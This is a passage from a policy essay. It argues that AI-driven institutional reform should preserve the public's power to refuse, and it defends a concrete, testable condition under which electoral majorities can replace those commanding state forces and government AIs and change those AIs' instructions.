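Removing obstacles is a sensible way to get more out of AI, but many of the obstacles are people who have to agree before something can happen. A regulator who can refuse a drug, a planning committee that can block a data centre and a civil servant who can question an order slow things down, and some of them give the public influence. A reform could satisfy Kapoor and colleagues' aims and still remove that influence by accident. Before removing a delay, reformers could ask who would lose the power to refuse, and give those people another way to exercise it. If change is as slow as Kapoor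 and colleagues expect, there should be time to do this one institution at a time.

### Is the condition too vague to plan by?

A planner might object that "influence" means different things to different people, whereas a stolen model or an engineered virus is easy to recognise. Kulveit and colleagues give this objection some support by admitting that nobody has a compelling vision of how advanced AI could run much of society while people kept meaningful influence, and that it is unclear what it would mean for such large systems to serve individuals.

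But a planner doesn't need a complete vision to write a usable minimum. A first version could read:

> At every national election, a majority of adults can replace the people who command the police, the army and the government's AIs, and can change those AIs' instructions. They can do this within two years, even if those in charge oppose it, at a cost of no more than 5% of one year's national income. The next electorate must be at least as able to do this.

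People could argue about the two years and the 5%, and someone would have to define "able", but that is a normal part of planning. Anthropic still finds its threshold for automated research hard to apply, but it hasn't concluded that it should stop watching for runaway research. Plans may also be vague about influence partly because people have done little work on it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says that roadmaps to superintelligence are detailed, while proposals for preparing society contain little of substance.

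The objection that the condition is contested is harder to answer. The condition favours majorities, and a majority could use its influence to oppress a minority, so it would have to be paired with protection for basic rights. Some people would also rather live under the trustee, knowing what they would give up. A democracy can settle that disagreement by voting, as long as it can vote again. Countries have no such procedure for settling it with each other. The Chinese Communist Party could hardly sign a treaty that let a majority of adults replace the people who command the army. Democracies would have to adopt the condition for themselves, and it would do nothing for people under one-party rule.
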